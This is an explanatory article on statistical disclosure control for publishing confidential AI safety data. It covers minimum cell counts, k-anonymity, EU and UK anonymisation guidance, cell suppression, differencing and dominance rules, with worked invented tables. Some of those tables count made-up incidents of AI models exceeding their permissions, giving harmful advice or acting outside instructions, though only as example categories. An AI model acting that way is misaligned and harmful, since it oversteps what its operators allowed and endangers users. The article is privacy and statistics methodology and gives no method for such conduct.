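# Minimum Group Sizes and Aggregation Rules for Publishing Confidential AI Incident and Safety Statistics

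## Who files confidential AI safety reports and how a statistic can expose them

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that census bureaus and other statistical offices use to publish figures from confidential records without revealing information about any one person or firm. Some methods withhold figures or make them coarser, and others alter the figures slightly before publication. The offices developed these methods for censuses and business surveys, but the companies that train and offer AI models (developers) and the authorities that supervise them now have the same problem with their safety records. The public has good reason to ask how often models fail, what people misuse them for and how many employees have raised safety concerns, but the records that hold the answers are full of things people said in confidence.

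### The confidential material and the people in it

User conversations are the largest store of confidential data. People tell AI models about illnesses, debts and quarrels at work, and developers run automated systems over the transcripts to count topics and kinds of misuse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drew about 250,000 conversations for each of three outside research groups in the spring of 2026, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The researchers received only descriptions and tallies. With a sample that large, a developer can discard every small group of conversations and still have plenty to publish.

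Reports from employees are scarcer. An employee might tell an internal safety channel, a board or a regulator that colleagues skipped a test or left a model poorly protected against theft. A single developer may receive only a handful of these reports in a quarter, and the people who most want to identify the employee may work in the same room.

Developers also report incidents to authorities, such as a model giving dangerous help or a system acting outside its instructions. California, for example, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, which must publish anonymised, aggregated summaries. Because companies file these reports themselves, a national total may combine reports from just four or five firms.

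A figure from any of these sources can expose four parties:

- **The reporter**, meaning the user, employee or company that supplied the information.
- **A person described in the report**, such as a manager whom an employee accuses, or a patient whom a faulty answer harmed.
- **A customer or deployment.** A deployment is a particular product, customer installation or internal use of a model, and readers may recognise one from a line as short as "one incident, hospital triage".
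- **The developer**, which readers may recognise in a table without company names if only one company sells that sort of product.

Protecting one of these parties does little to protect the others. A developer can withhold the name of every employee who complained and still reveal which hospital had the failure. Whether developers deserve protection at all is debatable. In the rules for its own releases, Anthropic counts the exposure of a recognisable company's unannounced product plans as a commercial harm, but it refuses to count an unflattering finding about how people use Claude.

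### Reading a person out of a table

Take an invented table of the concerns that employees of one developer raised in a quarter, each from a different person.

| Team | Skipped tests | Security lapses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Biosecurity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All teams | 5 | 7 | 12 |

Each entry in the table is a *cell*, such as the 6 for security lapses in the infrastructure team. A *contributor* is a person, account, customer or company whose data go into a figure. Here, the contributors are the twelve employees. The table is compiled from a file with one record per concern. A *direct identifier* in that file, such as an employee's name or work email address, identifies someone on its own. A *quasi-identifier* is an attribute that does not name anyone but can single a person out when combined with other attributes. For example,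 many employees may work in the Zurich office and several may have joined in March, but only one evaluation engineer may fit both descriptions.

The table can expose people in two ways. *Identity disclosure* means finding out whom a record or cell refers to. A biosecurity researcher who heard one teammate complain about an unlocked server now knows whose report the 1 is. *Attribute disclosure* means learning a fact about a known person, even without finding that person's record. If a manager in model evaluation hears that a certain engineer filed a report, the manager can tell from the row that it was about skipped tests, because all three of that team's concerns were. *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues, 2009) traces attribute disclosure in tables to empty cells. Here, the zero under security lapses can be as revealing as a 1 because it rules out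 the possibility that the engineer reported a lapse.

The table above is a table of counts, which gives the number of contributors in each cell. A table of amounts adds up some quantity over those contributors, such as the hours of disruption that a model failure caused at each customer. Statistical offices treat the two kinds separately, and *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own chapter. Tables of amounts carry an additional risk because one contributor can make up most of a cell's total.

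An incident figure can be both a count and an amount. "412 incidents at 20 customers" counts incidents, but it is also the sum of 20 amounts, one for each customer. If one customer had 390 of the incidents, the published total is close to that customer's own figure, and including the other 19 does little to hide it.

### k-anonymity and the minimum count

The computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced k-anonymity in a 1998 technical report, and each developed it further in papers published up to 2002. They were concerned with files of individual records from which the names had been removed. Sweeney had matched such a file of Massachusetts hospital data with a public voter list, using only birth date, sex and ZIP code, and found the records of the state's governor.

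A file is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k−1 others. A data holder can achieve this by making values coarser and deleting records that are still in groups smaller than k. "Evaluation engineer, Zurich, 14 May" may be unique in a file of employee concerns, while "engineer, Europe, second quarter" may cover five people, which gives k = 5. The National Health Service in England sets k at five for strong anonymisation of published health data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, cites this example in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* and adds that k-anonymity doesn't protect a secret that everyone in a group shares.

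Statistical offices had long used a simpler rule for tables, called a minimum count or threshold rule. An office publishes a cell only if it has at least a set number of contributors. Elliot and colleagues report that some agencies require five and others three. If a cell falls below the threshold, the office can merge categories, blank the cell out or round it.

k-anonymity is a property of records and a minimum count is a rule for tables. Neither guarantees the other, although people often describe a minimum count of five as "k-anonymity with k = 5". If a developer's file is 5-anonymous on team and quarter, a table by team and quarter will have no occupied cell below five. Splitting that table by subject of concern can still produce cells of one, because subject was not one of the quasi-identifiers. Conversely, a table by team may have five or more people in every cell while the file behind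 it also holds job titles and exact dates that make each record unique. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's promise of "k-anonymous statistics" unless the developer names the attributes and says whether it checked the file or the table.

### What "anonymous" means in law

Neither test settles whether a release is anonymous under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information as anonymous if it does not relate to an identified or identifiable living individual, but what counts as identifiable has long been disputed. The newest official interpretation is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. Under these guidelines, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even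 without knowing their name. For information to be anonymous, the chance of identifying someone must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero.

The text is still a draft. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026 and had published no final version by early December.

Data that meet all three of the draft's criteria are safely anonymous. Data that fail any of them need further analysis but may still be anonymous.

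- **No Record Isolation.** The data contain no combination of attribute values that is unique to one individual. The lone biosecurity concern in the invented table is such a combination.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere. An incident record that gives a date and a town fails if a local newspaper named the victim.
- **No Inference.** The data support no "specific and meaningful" conclusion. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the released data and does not follow from general knowledge.

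To check whether a conclusion depends on one person's data, the EDPB suggests producing the release twice, with and without that person's record. If the conclusion is the same both times, it did not come from that person's data. "Many users ask Claude about debt" passes this test, even if a reader then guesses that a particular neighbour asks about debt.

The inference criterion matters most for published tables, because the draft ties linkage mainly to individual records and states plainly that people can extract information about individuals from totals. In one of its examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn a combined €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in product engineering earn €480,000 of that total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. In another example, which resembles a safety survey,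 a line manager learns only how many team members chose each score from 1 to 5 on whether the company encourages people to learn from mistakes. If the whole team answered and nobody chose a score above 3, the manager knows that every member is critical, however large the team is and even if no score was chosen by only one person.

These examples also show that whether a statistic exposes someone depends on who reads it. If the pay report stays internal, the total reveals the sixth engineer's salary only to people who can open that report. The same data may therefore be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another (Chatzitheodorou, 2026, *It's all 'relative'*). Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?* calls this the biggest change from the EU regulators' 2014 opinion, whose three criteria survive under new names. The 2014 opinion expected a company to destroy the raw identifiers,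 a standard that a developer that has to keep its incident files could hardly have met. On the new reading, the developer can keep those files and still publish a table that is anonymous to the public, though the files remain personal data in its own hands.

The UK regulator's guidance on anonymisation requires a "motivated intruder" test, which imagines someone trying to identify a person from the data. Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office adopted guidance on anonymisation techniques for data protection* dates the guidance to 28 March 2025. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and will ask around or advertise for people who know more. This could be an estranged partner, a journalist or an industrial spy. A lucky guess does not count as identification, because the intruder needs some certainty that the information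 is about one particular person. The guidance is under review following a change in UK data law in June 2025.

In one of the ICO's examples, a public authority answered a researcher's yearly requests for figures on the participants in a programme three times, then refused the fourth. It refused because the number of participants had fallen, a high-profile event had given people a reason to look for them, and press reports and inquiries had made more detail public. AI incidents that make the news create the same conditions, so a breakdown that was safe to publish last year may be unsafe this year even if the method hasn't changed.

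Reporters are harder to protect from people with inside knowledge. The ICO warns that an employee may recognise a colleague on long-term sick leave in an absence statistic that would not identify them to a stranger. The EDPB lists colleagues and rogue employees among those who might identify someone, and cautions against assuming that people lack a motive. For its releases of conversation statistics, Anthropic uses the three European criteria and the British intruder test, and assumes the intruder has the most capable AI models available. It also assumes the intruder is an outsider who works only from what the company publishes. That assumption is fair for a random sample of Claude users, but for a table of employee concerns it would leave out the most likely intruder, someone who works for the company and may have read the internal reports.

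Anonymity in this legal sense protects the reporter and the person described if they are living individuals, but not a hospital or a developer. However, the EDPB notes that information about an organisation or an object can sometimes relate to a person too, as a car's service record does if someone uses it to judge the mechanic. An incident rate for a deployment that one engineer runs could be personal data in the same way. Statistical offices protect organisations as well. Elliot and colleagues define disclosure as the inappropriate attribution of information to an individual or an organisation. A developer needs this definition if it has promised its customers confidentiality.

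Protecting confidentiality can also remove useful information. A minimum count of five would remove every entry for the model evaluation and biosecurity teams from the invented table, including the three complaints about skipped tests that a regulator would most want to see. Evaluating each method therefore means asking which of the four parties it protects, against whom, and how much information the public loses as a result.

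## What a minimum count protects and what it leaves exposed

A minimum count of contributors per cell is a simple rule, and anyone can check a table against it in seconds. But publishers have never agreed on the number, and a table can expose contributors even if every visible cell meets the minimum.

### Where three, five, ten and eleven come from

A minimum of three contributors stops any one of them from working out another's figure by subtraction. Suppose a developer reports that an outage caused 100 hours of disruption at two customers. A customer that lost 40 hours can work out that the other lost 60. With three customers, it can work out only the combined loss of the other two. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, argues that three is the only threshold with an objective basis of this kind. Even this argument assumes that contributors keep their figures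 to themselves, since any two of the three customers could share their figures and work out the third's loss.

Ritchie found that thresholds above three rest mostly on custom. In 2003 a research facility at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) raised its threshold from three to ten. Its staff had run simulations, now lost, which suggested that subtracting one table from another rarely exposed anyone once the threshold passed five or six, so the results would have justified six or seven. An earlier version of the same paper, *Ten is the safest number that there's ever been* (Ritchie, 2021), explains that one researcher already used ten as a personal rule and that other users found it acceptable in a straw poll. Other facilities then copied the ONS. Griffiths, Greci and colleagues (2019) report in *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* that data owners set thresholds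 anywhere from 3 to 30. Australian government guidance, *Managing the risk of disclosure*, lists 3, 5 and 10 as common values and leaves the choice to the data holder.

Two American health agencies set minimum counts in their conditions for data use. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, forbids researchers to publish any count from 1 to 10. According to ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024), a guide for researchers who use these data, they may publish zeros but must not let readers derive a forbidden count from other figures. An archived CMS page bans any cell below 11, which read literally would include zeros. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets a slightly lower limit in the *Data Use Restrictions* for its online database WONDER, which bar users from publishing statistics that represent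 nine or fewer births or deaths. A researcher may publish a count of ten deaths from WONDER but not a count of ten Medicare patients. Neither agency's rule includes a calculation to support its threshold.

The CDC's minimum of ten is at least based on experience. Its National Center for Health Statistics used to withhold counts from 1 to 4, but in 2011 began withholding counts from 1 to 9 after finding that the old rule had failed to prevent disclosure of an individual's information. Washington State Department of Health's *Department of Health Agency Standards for Reporting Data with Small Numbers* (2018) describes this change and adopts the new rule for the state. The failure is evidence against a minimum of five, but it doesn't show that ten is enough, and the department warns that no rule can guarantee safety.

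One published minimum comes from a formula, but the formula measures reliability. The CDC's cancer statistics omit counts below 16, mainly to stop readers from drawing conclusions from unstable rates, though the CDC's *Suppression of Rates and Counts* also mentions patient confidentiality. If events occur independently, the standard error of a count *n* is about √*n*, or 1/√*n* of the count, which is 25 per cent for a count of 16.

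Ritchie tried to supply the missing evidence on disclosure by generating random tables of 500 to 10,000 people, applying thresholds from 3 to 30 and comparing pairs of tables. Higher thresholds made subtraction less likely to expose a count of 1 or 2. In one set of runs with 500 people, subtraction exposed no such count in 5 per cent of runs at a threshold of 3, and in 52 per cent at 30. But higher thresholds sometimes made hidden cells easier to recover. With 5,000 people, comparing row totals recovered almost nothing at thresholds of 3 and 10, but it recovered hidden cells in half of the runs at 30. A higher threshold creates more blanks, and readers can fill in a blank that is the only one in its row if they find the row's total in another table. Ritchie concluded that there was no evidence that a threshold of ten is better or worse than any other.

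A calculation alone could not settle the matter either, because somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The UK's Government Analysis Function tells statisticians to consider how sensitive the variables are and how many people are at risk, and describes sensitivity as subjective. In health research, ehealthinformation.ca's *Re-identification risk threshold literature review* defends the usual risk thresholds by citing precedents.

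### Withholding the small cells in an incident table

Suppose a fictional developer has sorted one quarter's 140 incidents by product and type. For now, assume that a different person reported each one.

| | Coding product | Consumer chat | Internal use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 14 | 31 | 2 | 47 |
| Exceeded permissions | 22 | 3 | 9 | 34 |
| Harmful advice | 1 | 58 | 0 | 59 |
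| Total | 37 | 92 | 11 | 140 |

With a minimum of five, the developer withholds the 2, the 3 and the 1. Statisticians call this *primary suppression*. If the totals stay in the table, it achieves nothing:

- Data exposure in internal use: 47 − 14 − 31 = 2
- Exceeded permissions in consumer chat: 34 − 22 − 9 = 3
- Harmful advice in the coding product: 59 − 58 − 0 = 1

Raising the minimum to ten doesn't help. The developer now withholds the 9 as well, but a reader can still recover the 2 from its row, then the 9 from the internal-use column (11 − 2 − 0), and then the 3 from the middle row. Percentages can also reveal withheld counts. If the developer mentions that 3.3 per cent of the 92 consumer chat incidents involved exceeded permissions, readers can work out that there were three. In a similar example from ResDAC, one table shows 200 patients with diabetes and another shows that 4 per cent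 of them had advanced cancer.

The usual remedy is *complementary suppression*, which means hiding more cells to protect the first ones. Every row or column with a hidden cell needs at least two. Here, the three small cells are in different rows and different columns, so the developer must hide at least three more, and only two sets of exactly three would work.

One option is to hide the 31, the 22 and the 0. Let *x* be the hidden number of harmful-advice incidents in internal use. The harmful-advice row totals 59 and its visible cells add up to 58, so the coding product's count in that row must be 1 − *x*. The coding column totals 37 and its visible cells add up to 14, so its exceeded-permissions count must be 23 − (1 − *x*), or 22 + *x*. The remaining hidden cells can be written in terms of *x* in the same way.

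| | Coding product | Consumer chat | Internal use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 14 | 31 + *x* | 2 − *x* | 47 |
| Exceeded permissions | 22 + *x* | 3 − *x* | 9 | 34 |
| Harmful advice | 1 − *x* | 58 | *x* | 59 |
| Total | 37 | 92 | 11 | 140 |

A count can't be negative, so *x* must be 0 or 1. Although the developer has concealed 59 of the 140 incidents, or 42 per cent, a reader can narrow the table to two possibilities. Both show exactly one harmful-advice incident outside consumer chat.

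The other option is to hide the 14, the 9 and the 58. This time, let *y* be the hidden number of harmful-advice incidents in the coding product.

| | Coding product | Consumer chat | Internal use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 15 − *y* | 31 | 1 + *y* | 47 |
| Exceeded permissions | 22 | 2 + *y* | 10 − *y* | 34 |
| Harmful advice | *y* | 59 − *y* | 0 | 59 |
| Total | 37 | 92 | 11 | 140 |

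Now *y* can be any whole number from 0 to 10, which gives eleven possible tables. This pattern protects better because the three small cells can all rise while the larger ones fall, whereas in the first pattern the small cells can only fall, and only slightly. But it conceals 87 incidents, or 62 per cent, including the largest cell, which holds the 58 cases of harmful advice in consumer chat.

Software can choose which cells to hide. *Statistical disclosure control for HESA*, a review for the UK's student statistics agency, notes that the program tau-ARGUS lets users set a penalty for hiding each cell. If a developer set each penalty to the cell's number of incidents and checked nothing else, the program would pick the first pattern, which hides fewer incidents but protects hardly anyone. The developer also has to require a minimum range of possible values for each small cell.

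Labels for the blanks can also help readers work out the hidden counts. Suppose the developer marks the three small cells "<5", marks the others "withheld", and explains that "<5" means 1 to 4. In the first pattern, 1 − *x* must then be at least 1, so *x* is 0 and the reader can recover the original table. In the second, *y*, 1 + *y* and 2 + *y* must all lie between 1 and 4, so *y* is 1 or 2 and only two of the eleven tables remain possible. Using the same symbol for every blank avoids this, although readers who know the threshold can still rule out some tables.

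A developer could leave the withheld incidents out of the totals instead of hiding more cells. Ritchie describes this as good practice for researchers, but it fails if the true totals appear elsewhere. The adjusted column totals here would be 36, 89 and 9. If a separate table of incidents by month gave the true totals of 37, 92 and 11, a reader could subtract to find that the columns had 1, 3 and 2 withheld incidents.

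Merging categories often works better than hiding cells, and the Washington State Department of Health tells its analysts to try merging first where possible. Merging just two products or two incident types would always leave a small cell in this table. But the developer could merge both the two customer products and the data exposure and exceeded permissions categories. That leaves cells of 70 and 11 for the merged incident type and 59 and 0 for harmful advice, with every incident still shown. Readers would learn that all the harmful advice came from customer products, but not whether it came from coding or chat.

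### Large groups in which everyone has the same secret

Suppose the developer adds a breakdown by cause of the nine internal-use incidents in which a model exceeded its permissions, and it shows that all nine happened because an employee had switched off a safeguard. Nine is well above the minimum of five, but anyone who knows that a certain colleague reported one of these incidents now knows its cause. If employees report their own incidents, that person also knows that the colleague switched off the safeguard.

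This is attribute disclosure for a whole group. sdcTools' *Frequency tables*, the chapter on counts in the European handbook by Hundepool and colleagues, calls it a much neglected threat. It can also occur when the group is not quite uniform. If eight of the nine employees had switched off a safeguard, the ninth would know that all the others had.

Computer scientists proposed two stricter rules in response. The first, *l-diversity*, requires every group to contain a good mix of sensitive values. In the version that Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, tested, *p* is the share of the group with each value, and the group passes if

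−Σ *p* log *p* ≥ log *l*.

The left-hand side is the entropy of the group, which is highest when every value is equally common. If all nine incidents have the same cause, the entropy is zero and the group fails for any *l* above 1. If eight incidents share one cause and the ninth has another, the entropy is about 0.35 (using natural logarithms), the same as for 1.4 equally common causes, so the group fails at *l* = 2 even though it contains two causes.

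The other rule, *t-closeness*, requires the distance between the mix of values in each group and the mix in the whole table to be no more than *t*. One way to measure this distance is the share of the group that would have to change category to match the overall mix. Of the 11 internal-use incidents, 9 involved exceeded permissions, compared with 34 of all 140 incidents. To match the overall mix, 58 per cent of the internal-use incidents would have to change category. This is a distance of 0.58, so a limit of 0.4 would rule out publishing the internal-use column.

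This is a serious defect for safety statistics. The table is meant to report findings such as that models used inside the company mostly fail by exceeding their permissions, but such a finding counts as a leak under t-closeness because the group differs from the rest. Both rules also need far more data than a minimum count. In a census file of 70,187 people, Ganta and colleagues found that requiring at least 10 people per group produced groups of about 45 on average, because their method of merging categories was coarse. Adding l-diversity with *l* = 5 raised the average to about 450, and t-closeness with *t* = 0.4 raised it to nearly 1,300, so a developer with 140 incidents could not form one group of either size.

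### Zeros

CMS and Washington State both allow researchers to publish zeros, reasoning that an empty cell has nobody in it to expose. But the Washington department warns of exceptions. For example, if a survey at one school shows that zero students avoided drugs, this reveals that every student there has used them.

The zero in the incident table means that no internal user reported harmful advice. Whether this reveals anything depends on what readers expected. The HESA review distinguishes *structural zeros*, which follow from how things work, from zeros that tell readers something new. If employees only use the model to run code, nobody would have expected harmful advice, so the zero reveals nothing. If they also use it as a medical helpline, anyone who knows that a particular employee filed a report can infer that it was not about harmful advice, as in the earlier table of employee concerns.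 If the count for an entire team were zero, its manager would learn that a suspected complainant had not complained through that channel.

According to the review, offices tend to treat all zeros as sensitive because software can't easily identify the structural ones. They withhold zeros along with small counts, so readers can't tell which is which. This is a problem for a safety table, because "no incidents" and "up to four incidents" are very different findings.

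### Subtracting one release from another

Two tables can each be safe alone and still differ by a single person. Suppose the developer publishes year-to-date totals, and the cell for exceeded permissions in internal use is 9 after the first quarter and 10 after the second. Both figures pass the minimum, but together they show that there was exactly one such incident between April and June. A corrected table has the same effect if it adds one late report. A regional edition can also expose a single incident. If there were 22 incidents worldwide and 21 outside Europe, there was one in Europe.

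This is *differencing*, and it can happen whenever two tables cover almost the same people. It can also happen when the categories differ between tables. In an example from sdcTools, one table groups people who work under 20 hours a week and another groups those who work under 25. Subtracting the first from the second leaves one man who works between 20 and 24 hours.

The Washington department found a case in its own birth records and published it with the place names changed. One postal area straddled two counties. The postal areas in or overlapping County B had 1,422 births, while County B itself had 1,421. One mother in the shared area therefore lived in County A, and a neighbour with access to both sets of tables could have learned how many earlier pregnancies she had had. If the department hid counts from 1 to 4 in the postal table, a reader could tell only that there were between 0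 and 7 such mothers. Hiding counts from 1 to 9 widened the range to between 0 and 23. This is the best argument for a minimum of ten over five, because hiding more counts makes the totals an intruder would subtract less certain. But the protection was partly luck. The department points out that if the three small counts hidden under the lower rule had all been 4, readers could have narrowed the answer to 0 or 1.

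No minimum count solves the problem in general. Ritchie observes that for any table, subtracting some other table would isolate a single person, and a publisher cannot check against every table that anyone has produced or will produce. Even checking only past releases quickly becomes impractical. According to the HESA review, comparing a new table with *N* old ones takes *N* checks, but comparing it with every pair of old ones takes on the order of *N*².

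Statistical offices manage this by planning the full set of tables in advance and keeping the categories fixed. Developers could do the same for a quarterly report, but the first table they published would then limit every later one. They would have to count late reports in the quarter they arrive instead of correcting old tables, and avoid giving journalists or legislators slightly different breakdowns on request.

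### Overlapping releases from different organisations

A developer can keep track of its own tables, but it cannot control those of a regulator, customer or rival that holds data about the same people. Ganta and colleagues illustrate the risk with two imaginary hospitals that publish patient files with the names removed. An employer knows Alice's age and postal area, and that she visited both hospitals. Four records in the first file could be hers and six in the second, so each file meets the usual standard. But AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both sets of matching records, so the employer can infer that Alice has it.

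They then tested how often this would work on real census data. They drew two samples from each of two files, with 5,000 people appearing in both samples, and made each sample 5-anonymous separately, treating occupation as the secret. Intersecting the two lists of possible occupations revealed the exact occupation of about 12 per cent of the shared people in one file and about 60 per cent in the other. In the second file, the intruder could narrow the occupation to four or fewer possibilities for about 95 per cent of them.

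The second file had 247 occupation codes and the first had only 14. With few categories, most groups contain nearly all of them, so intersecting two groups rules out few. Incident tables with a handful of broad types are therefore safer in this respect than tables with hundreds of detailed failure codes. Larger groups also reduced the success rate. l-diversity and t-closeness helped, but considerable exposure remained because two varied lists may still share only one item.

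The experiment assumed that the intruder knew who was in both samples and could find each person's group. A stranger would rarely know this about users of an AI model, but an employer might know it about an employee who had reported the same failure to the developer and to a regulator. If both published causes by region and job type, the employee's two groups could have only a few causes in common.

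Ganta and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw in the rules, which were designed for a single release. But it means a developer can't certify a table as safe by looking at that table alone. Differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit how much one person's data can change a release, has a guarantee for combined releases. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) found that much less is known about how other risk measures behave as releases accumulate. It warns that an agency might have to scrap a planned publication because it interacts badly with earlier ones, even if each seemed safe alone.

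### Counting reports instead of people

The example so far has assumed that a different person reported each of the 140 incidents. In practice, one worried employee may have filed all nine reports of exceeded permissions in internal use. The cell would show 9 and pass a minimum of five, even though only one person contributed to it. Colleagues who knew about that employee's campaign would recognise the figure immediately.

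The same problem arises in any data with more than one level. The HESA review gives the example of a cell of twenty students who all attend one university, which may breach the university's confidentiality. Griffiths and colleagues describe how business statistics based on individual sites, such as supermarket branches, can expose the company that owns them all. The 14 data exposures in the coding product could likewise come from 14 different people at one customer, in which case the count would hide the reporters reasonably well but not the customer.

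The developer must therefore decide whom the table protects and count those parties. A cell might need at least five reporters and at least five customers, whatever the number of incidents. Protecting customers may also require rules about each one's share of the total. If a channel accepts truly anonymous reports, the developer can't tell whether two reports came from the same person, so it can't tell whether a cell meets the minimum number of reporters.

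### Rare and severe incidents

A minimum count hides the rarest types of incident, which in safety tend to include the worst. Suppose a developer has an average of two severe incidents of some type per quarter, and they occur independently. With a minimum of five, the figure would be published in only about 5 per cent of quarters, or roughly once in five years. In nearly all the others, readers would see a blank or a zero. Combining four quarters raises the average to eight, so a yearly figure would be published in about 90 per cent of years. Readers would have to wait up to a year for it, however, and with a minimum of ten it would appear in only about 28 per cent of years.

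The blanks also hide trends. Readers can't distinguish a fall from four severe incidents to one from a rise from one to four, because those counts are all left blank. As a developer's safety record improves, more of its table is blank, and a smaller developer with a worse record per user may have no published counts.

Small counts can show that an event has happened, but they are too unstable to give reliable rates, which is why statisticians often say they have little value. A count of 3 has a relative standard error of about 58 per cent, so nobody should use it to compare two products. But one case is enough to show that a model has helped someone make a weapon. Ritchie makes a similar point about health and business data, where the small numbers that a threshold removes may be crucial for policy.

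Small counts are also less dangerous than the rule implies. Ritchie points out that a count of 1 identifies someone only if the reader can link it to a known person, and reveals something new only if the table adds a further fact. Griffiths and colleagues note that publishers often release counts of two or three for rare cancers across the whole UK, because nobody could work out who the patients are without a further breakdown. They would accept some risk of exposure for a large enough benefit, such as when one participant in a drug trial has a severe reaction and the result leads to the drug's withdrawal.

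Publishers do not always agree on which counts are safe to publish. Griffiths and colleagues recount how the UK's Department of Health refused to release small counts of late abortions, arguing that readers could identify the women. The High Court ruled in 2011 that the department should publish the counts because they were no longer personal data.

Under the Washington department's written exceptions, staff may publish yearly counts from 1 to 9 for the state or a county if they add no further breakdown. In an outbreak or another emergency, senior officials can approve the release of smaller numbers within one to three days. The department recommends that such releases give at most the person's gender, decade of age and county.

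A developer could do the same by reporting "one severe incident this year" for the whole company, without the product, the date or the source. But a Washington county has thousands of residents, most of whom have never met the patient. A severe incident inside a developer may have had six witnesses, and if one of them filed the report, the other five may be able to guess who it was from the count alone.

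## Totals built from a few companies or deployments

A regulator that adds up incident reports from several developers has to protect companies as well as people, and companies are harder to hide. A table may cover thousands of users but only four or five developers. People in the industry know who those developers are and roughly how big they are, and one developer may account for most of the total. Each developer can also subtract its own figure from the total to get the combined figure for the others.

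For business surveys, statistical offices assume that anyone trying to work out a company's figure from published totals is a competitor or someone else who knows the industry well. *Magnitude tabular data*, the chapter on amounts in the European handbook by Hundepool and colleagues, adds that a company that expects its figure to leak may refuse to answer the next survey, or give inaccurate answers if the survey is compulsory. A regulator that relies on AI developers to report their own failures faces the same risk.

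### Why two companies are too few and three may be

If a total covers only two developers, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's, as the two customers could in the outage example. With three developers, the figures are safe only if no two developers share theirs. An auditor or insurer that works for two of the three could also work out the third's figure, even if the companies don't conspire.

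A total needs at least *m* + 2 contributors to stop *m* of them from pooling their figures and working out another company's exact figure. The other two are the target and a company whose figure the *m* companies don't know. The European chapter still recommends a minimum of three in most cases, because an office can't tell which companies share figures. A regulator with only four or five developers in the table could not set the minimum much higher anyway.

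A minimum count also ignores size, so a total can pass it and still be close to the largest company's own figure.

### The dominance rule

Statistical offices have two main rules for unequal contributors. Call the total *X* and the contributions *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, with the largest first. Under a *dominance rule*, a total is unsafe if the *n* largest contributors make up more than *k* per cent of it:

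*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) × *X*

*Producing Safe Tables*, a chapter in the manual for the program tau-ARGUS, describes a limit of 70 per cent on the three largest contributors' combined share of a total as "not uncommon". That limit would block every total from four developers, because the three largest of four always contribute at least 75 per cent.

Some offices limit only the largest contributor's share of a total, but the second-largest contributor may still be able to estimate the largest one's figure closely. In an example from the European chapter, the two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. The largest has half the total, well under a limit of 90 per cent. But the second-largest can subtract its own 49,000 from the total and conclude that the largest contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2 per cent too high.

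### The p% rule

The *p% rule* starts from this subtraction. The second-largest contributor knows *X* and *x*₂, so its best upper estimate of the largest is

*X* − *x*₂ = *x*₁ + (*x*₃ + *x*₄ + …)

The estimate is too high by the combined figure of all the smaller contributors. A total is unsafe if that error is less than *p* per cent of the true value:

*X* − *x*₂ − *x*₁ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

If the largest company's figure is safe from the second-largest company, every company's figure is safe from every other company, provided that none of them cooperate, so it is enough to check this one pair. Daalmans and de Waal (2010) derive this for Statistics Netherlands in *A general formulation of the secondary cell suppression problem*. When one company estimates another's figure by subtracting its own from the total, the error is the sum of all the other companies' figures. That sum is smallest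 when the two companies are the two largest, and it is smallest as a percentage of the target's figure when the target is the largest.

Suppose developers A, B, C and D report 40, 25, 3 and 2 incidents, and a regulator wants to publish the total of 70. B could then subtract its own 25 and estimate that A had 45, which is only 5 incidents, or 12.5 per cent, above A's true figure.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
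|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | 4 | Pass |
| No company above 75% | 40/70 = 57% | Pass |
| No two companies above 85% | 65/70 = 93% | Fail |
| *p* = 10 | 5/40 = 12.5% | Pass |
| *p* = 15 | 5/40 = 12.5% | Fail |
| *p* = 10, if B and C cooperate | 2/40 = 5% | Fail |

The rules disagree partly because the 85 per cent limit is stricter than *p* = 10. The European chapter converts a two-company limit of *k* per cent into a *p* of 100(100 − *k*)/*k*, which makes 85 per cent comparable to *p* = 17.6. But even a two-company limit of 90.9 per cent, which matches *p* = 10, would block this total. The two-company limit compares the 5 incidents from C and D with the total of 70, while the p% rule compares them with A's 40. Because B is trying to estimate A's figure, the chapter prefers the p% rule and regards the two-company limit as overprotective.

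Both rules need an amount from each company, such as its number of incidents. If a table only counts how many developers had an incident, each of those developers contributes exactly one, and *Producing Safe Tables* calls the rules useless for such counts.

### What rivals already know

The p% rule assumes that B knows nothing about C and D except that their figures can't be negative. B often knows more. If the regulator says that four developers reported incidents, C and D must have at least one each, so B can lower its estimate of A from 45 to 43. This is only 7.5 per cent too high, even though the total passed the rule at *p* = 10.

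The *prior-posterior rule* allows for such knowledge by adding a second number, *q*, which measures how closely rivals can already estimate the other contributions. A total is unsafe if the smaller contributors' combined figure is less than *p*/*q* times the largest figure. If B can guess the combined figure of C and D to within 50 per cent (*q* = 50), *p* = 10 becomes as strict as *p* = 20 and the total is unsafe.

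Counts of severe incidents may be so small that percentages are misleading. Suppose one developer reports two severe incidents and three others report one each, for a total of five. Under the p% rule, a developer with one incident can conclude only that the largest count is at most four, which is 100 per cent too high, so the total passes easily. But once the regulator says that four developers reported incidents, the one with two knows that each of the others had exactly one.

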